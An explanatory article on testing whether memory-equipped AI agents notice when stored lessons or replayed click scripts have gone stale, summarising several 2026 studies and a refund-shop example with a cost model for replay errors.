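Some agents store memories outside the model, where a tester can open, copy or delete them. After a task, the agent might save a script of clicks, a short lesson such as "check the delivery status before refunding", or notes on where things are and which rules apply. It retrieves these when a similar task comes up. These agents are meant to reuse what they stored, unlike a model that repeats a sequence fixed in its weights. The tester wants to know whether the agent notices when a stored solution no longer fits.

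### Comparing the agent with and without its memory

In the refund shop, the test works like this:

1. Start with an empty memory and run the agent on the original state until it succeeds and saves something.
2. Read what it saved and keep a copy.
3. Choose an edit that makes the saved solution wrong. "Refund A102 for $75" becomes wrong when A103 arrives. "Refund the most expensive delivered order" stays right, so it needs a procedure edit, such as the approval rule.
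4. Reset the shop, apply the edit, load the copied memory and repeat the request several times. Reload the copy before each run, or the agent may learn about the edit from the previous one.
5. Do the same with an empty memory, and run both versions on the original state too.

Suppose the tester runs each combination ten times and gets these results:

| Agent | Correct in the original state | Correct in the edited state | Stale answers in the edited state |
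|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Without memory | 7 | 7 | 0 |

With the memory, the agent succeeds three more times when nothing has changed and four fewer times when A103 has arrived. The runs without memory also show that the agent can do the edited task. If those runs had also produced stale answers, the memory would not be the only cause, and the tester would have to look for the other causes described earlier.

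The tester should also confirm in the logs that the agent retrieved the memory, because an agent that never opens its memory will pass the edited task as easily as one that checks each stored solution. A null edit is also useful for identifying agents that discard their memory after any change. Such agents are safe but gain little from having a memory.

### Lessons that the agent rewrites

One way to prevent stale reuse is to have the agent revise each lesson, if needed, before acting on it. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this. Each memory contains a lesson and a description of the situation it came from. The agent retrieves up to three memories and compares the old situations with the current one. It then keeps a lesson unchanged, rewrites it, or rejects it and relies on its own reasoning.

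To test whether the agent makes this comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 situations from ALFWorld, the household simulation, and 1,000 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each, the agent had retrieved a memory that applied. GPT-5.1 then made one small factual change to each situation so that the memory no longer applied. In one ALFWorld example, the agent is looking for a mug, and the memory advises searching open surfaces if the drawers are empty. The edit puts a mug in the drawer. In a WebShop example, the memory advises buying a product once it meets all the requirements, and the edit raises the price from $19.99 to $59.99, above the $50 limit.

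The table shows what the agent did with the memories, in percent.

| Benchmark | Situation | Passed on unchanged | Rewritten | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Original | 46.0 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| ALFWorld | Edited | 37.3 | 56.3 | 6.4 |
| WebShop | Original | 0.0 | 27.9 | 72.1 |
| WebShop | Edited | 0.0 | 21.2 | 78.8 |

In ALFWorld, the agent rejected about 6 memories before the edits and 64 after them, a difference too large to put down to chance. But it still passed along more than a third of the memories unchanged. In WebShop, it rejected a much higher share of the memories that didn't apply, but it also rejected 72% of those that did.

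Wu and colleagues scored only the text from the rewriting step and did not let the agent continue with the task, so the 37% figure does not measure how often the agent acted on outdated advice. When the agent acts, it sees the current situation as well as the lesson, so it might take the mug anyway. Both examples are also conditional, and "If the drawers are empty, look elsewhere" is harmless advice to an agent that has just found a mug in a drawer.

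GPT-5.1 wrote the edits, and the researchers describe no separate check that each edit made its memory inapplicable, so some of the unchanged memories may still have been good advice. The experiment also counts a lesson as rewritten whether the new version is right or wrong. It supports the claim that small changes in the situation influence the rewriting, but it doesn't show how often the agent would do the wrong thing. To measure that, the tester would have to make the same edits in the running simulator and check the final state.

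The researchers did measure task success on unedited tasks, both with and without memory. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 83.0% of the time without memory, 79.6% with unrevised memories and 85.2% with revised ones. In rooms with unfamiliar layouts, the figures were 83.0%, 82.4% and 85.9%. Unrevised memories may therefore have slightly hurt performance overall, but ALFWorld's standard test sets have fewer than 150 tasks each, so a gap of two or three points amounts to only a few tasks.

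### Memories that teach the wrong rule

A memory can also be misleading from the start if all the saved examples share a feature that has nothing to do with the right answer. For example, if every order the agent has refunded so far was for headphones, its memory fits the rule "refund headphones" as well as it fits the true rule.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, tested this with what they call counterfactual queries. In one experiment, the memory held six film reviews with their ratings, and every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then asked about new negative reviews with the tag, where the cue stays but the answer should change, and new positive reviews without it, where the cue is gone but the answer should stay the same. The first kind corresponds to an output-changing edit and the second to a null edit, except that the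 researchers changed the question rather than an environment.

They also tried to detect the problem before the model answered, using its hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Let M be the set of saved examples, qᵢ the question from example i, and M₋ᵢ the memory with that example left out. Let h be the hidden state just before the model answers, and q′ the counterfactual query. Their method, FAME, calculates

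Δ = average over i of [ h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ) ]

Δ is how far the new query moves the model from its usual state when it uses this memory. If the answer should change, FAME checks whether Δ points towards the new answer. If the answer should stay the same, FAME checks whether Δ is still within the memory's normal range.

The researchers scored FAME by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of misleading memory above a random case of sound memory, where guessing scores 0.5. FAME scored 0.92 when the tag stayed but the answer should have changed, and 0.97 when the tag was removed but the answer should have stayed the same. On more realistic problems in mathematics, programming and logic, it scored between 0.72 and 0.86. The size of Δ alone scored only 0.08 in the first of these tests, far worse than guessing, because a model should show a large movement when the answer has changed.

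A tester with a reference answer can use the model's answers to identify misleading memories, as Tran and colleagues did when they decided which cases were misleading. They still argue that you can't detect a misleading memory from answers alone, because the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. FAME would be more useful where no reference answer exists, but it requires access to the model's internals. The main results come from Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model that received its "memory" as examples in the prompt and had no tools.

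In one of their problems, the saved examples all doubled a total. The model correctly answered a new question with 50 when it had one to eight examples, but with 12 or more it doubled the total and answered 100. An agent that passes with a nearly empty memory may therefore fail after months of use, so the tester should try memories of a realistic size.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied misleading patterns in complete memory systems. The researchers put records into the memory in which some feature went along with success without causing it. They used three kinds of pattern:

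- The common cause is on record. In ALFWorld, agents that visit the fridge early often succeed, but only because they are doing tasks that involve cooling something, and the memory includes the type of task.
- The common cause is missing from the record. Well-trained agents both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, but nothing in the memory describes their training.
- The selection of records creates the pattern. Both good technique and a lucky starting position make attempts short. If the system retrieves only short attempts, the position will seem to matter more than it does.

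They then asked questions that suggested the wrong inference, such as whether an agent should keep exploring in a spiral. The next table shows results in percent for Qwen3.6-27B in ALFWorld with two of the four memory systems. The last three columns show how often the model reasoned from the misleading pattern.

| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Cause on record | Cause missing | Selected records |
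|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

The system that helped most on ordinary tasks was also the most easily misled, probably because the search that finds useful records also finds misleading ones. The comparison with no memory is a little unfair because a model that never saw the planted records had no chance to learn from them. A better control would be a memory of the same size with the pattern broken. Many of the questions also require predicting success rather than choosing an action, so the figures don't measure how often agents act wrongly.

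CAMEL, a correction from the same paper, adjusts how the system represents and ranks its records so that shared context counts for less. With a Llama 4 model and another memory system, G-Memory, it reduced how often the agent reasoned from the hardest pattern in ALFWorld, from 57.6% to 38.3%, and raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. But CAMEL doesn't check whether a record is still true, so a note that A102 is the most expensive delivered order would still count as relevant after A103 arrived and made it false.

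### Changes in the middle of a series of tasks

An agent in regular use faces one change after another, and no tester resets its memory between them. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind MATH-Perturb), introduces a benchmark for this called ReScopeBench. It has 352 tasks across 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema booking system and an emergency dispatch centre. In each workplace, the agent works through a series of 16 to 32 tasks that draw on the same locations and rules. At one to three points in the series, something changes without notice. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery policy stays the same.

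Every model went through each series of tasks twice, once keeping its notes and once losing them after each task. The agents could look up only a limited amount, so they couldn't rediscover everything each time. This is close to the procedure for the refund shop, except that the environment carries over from task to task and can diverge between the two runs.

Across the 20 models, agents scored an average of about 60 out of 100 with their notes and 18 without. On the first task after a change, agents with notes scored about 36. The next table shows results for three of the strongest models.

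| Model | Without notes | With notes | With notes, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

Harder tasks don't fully explain the drop. Huang and colleagues also compared the two series task by task and found that the advantage of having notes shrank by 36 to 40 points when a location, a tool or the supply of a resource changed. By the fourth affected task, almost all of the advantage had returned after location changes, but it was still about 9 points lower after tool changes. A falling score doesn't prove that agents acted on old notes, since they may have run out of budget while looking for the new arrangement. Counting the failures in which the agent used the old location or tool would give a stale-answer rate.

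The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra grade the agents' notes, including its own, while programs scored the tasks. In 487 cases, a model had correctly recorded everything that was about to change, along with something that wasn't. In these cases, the notes contained only 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% by the fourth. Throughout, they kept 88% to 91% of what was still true. Some of the delay in adding new information was unavoidable, because an agent can't record a change until a task reveals it.

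Agents don't always update after an obvious failure. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools, with only one group working reliably at a time. Partway through a session, the reliable group changed. The agents received no warning, but they could see their calls fail. Control sessions branched off at the same point and continued without the change.

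After a switch to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to call the working tools at all in 57% of turns, compared with 19% in the control sessions. GPT-5.5's rates were lower, at 13% and 2%, partly because it tended to call several groups at once. Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro always included the working tools after such a switch, but Gemini improved only a little and MiMo-V2.5 got worse. Developers who rely on such an instruction should therefore test it on the model they use. The instruction also doesn't help with a stale refund, because the refund goes through without an error.

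### Replaying clicks on the current screen

Saved scripts avoid the most work because the model doesn't have to plan each step again. EchoPath, from Zhao and colleagues, replays saved scripts by finding stored pictures of buttons on the current screen. On 159 desktop tasks from OSWorld, the first attempt took a median of about 572,000 tokens and 4.5 minutes. With GPT-5.5, replaying the saved version took a median of 20,370 tokens and about two minutes, and succeeded 91.2% of the time. Synapse, an older method that shows the model a past trajectory and lets it plan again, succeeded 91.8% of the time but used 586,386 tokens and took more than five minutes.

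When EchoPath can't find a button but the rest of the situation looks right, it asks the model to locate just that button and then continues the script. It abandons the script and returns to ordinary planning only for larger problems, such as a missing document or the wrong application.

In a test on 200 stored clicks, EchoPath found the target about 95% of the time after the researchers resized the screen, and it was never off by more than 10 pixels. When several targets looked alike, it mostly declined to click, which is sensible when, for example, every row of a table has a "Refund" button.

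The check on the starting situation is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tried it on 50 screens that didn't suit the script, most of them from a different application, and it accepted 11 of them. A change in one order's delivery status is far harder to detect than the wrong application. The main experiment doesn't test such changes either. The right outcome never changed, so the 91.2% success rate measures invariance.

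### Weighing the savings against stale actions

Let S be the average saving from a replay, q the chance that the stored solution has become wrong, m the chance that the checks miss this, and L the loss from one stale action. As long as q is small, replay is worthwhile on average if roughly

S > q × m × L

EchoPath's medians suggest that it saves about 550,000 tokens and 2.4 minutes per run. Suppose the right refund has changed in 1 run out of 100. If the checks miss 22% of these changes, as they did with the unsuitable screens, the shop issues one wrong refund in about 455 runs and saves about 18 hours over those runs. If the checks miss every such change, which is more realistic for a delivery status, it issues one wrong refund in every 100 runs and saves about four hours. A shop might accept either error rate for a $75 refund that it can reverse, but both would be far too high for an agent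 that deletes customer accounts.

Better checks reduce m, but each check covers only some edits. The next table shows the results of several checks on the three edits in the refund shop, assuming the request stays the same and the stored script refunds $75 on A102.

| Check before the refund | A102 repriced to $80 | A103 delivered | Approval needed above $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the stored button on the screen | Misses | Misses | Catches only if the button has changed |
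| Fill in new details from the request | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Look up the price of A102 again | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Search again for the most expensive delivered order and its price | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Compare the policy page with a saved copy | Misses | Misses | Catches |

EchoPath uses the first two checks, which handle a moved window or a new phone number well but don't establish whether the refund is still right. The fourth and fifth checks together cover all three edits. Asking the model whether a memory still applies, as MemHarness does, could in principle catch any of the edits, but only if the agent has the current orders and policy in its context. Even then, the ALFWorld results suggest that the agent would often miss the change.

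Comparing the whole order table with a saved copy would also catch both changes to the orders, but the agent would have to plan again every time a customer bought something. Searching again for the right order takes a single query and leaves the script usable after a null edit. The agent can still replay the clicks that open the shop and bring up the refund form, as long as it runs the search and reads the policy just before it pays.
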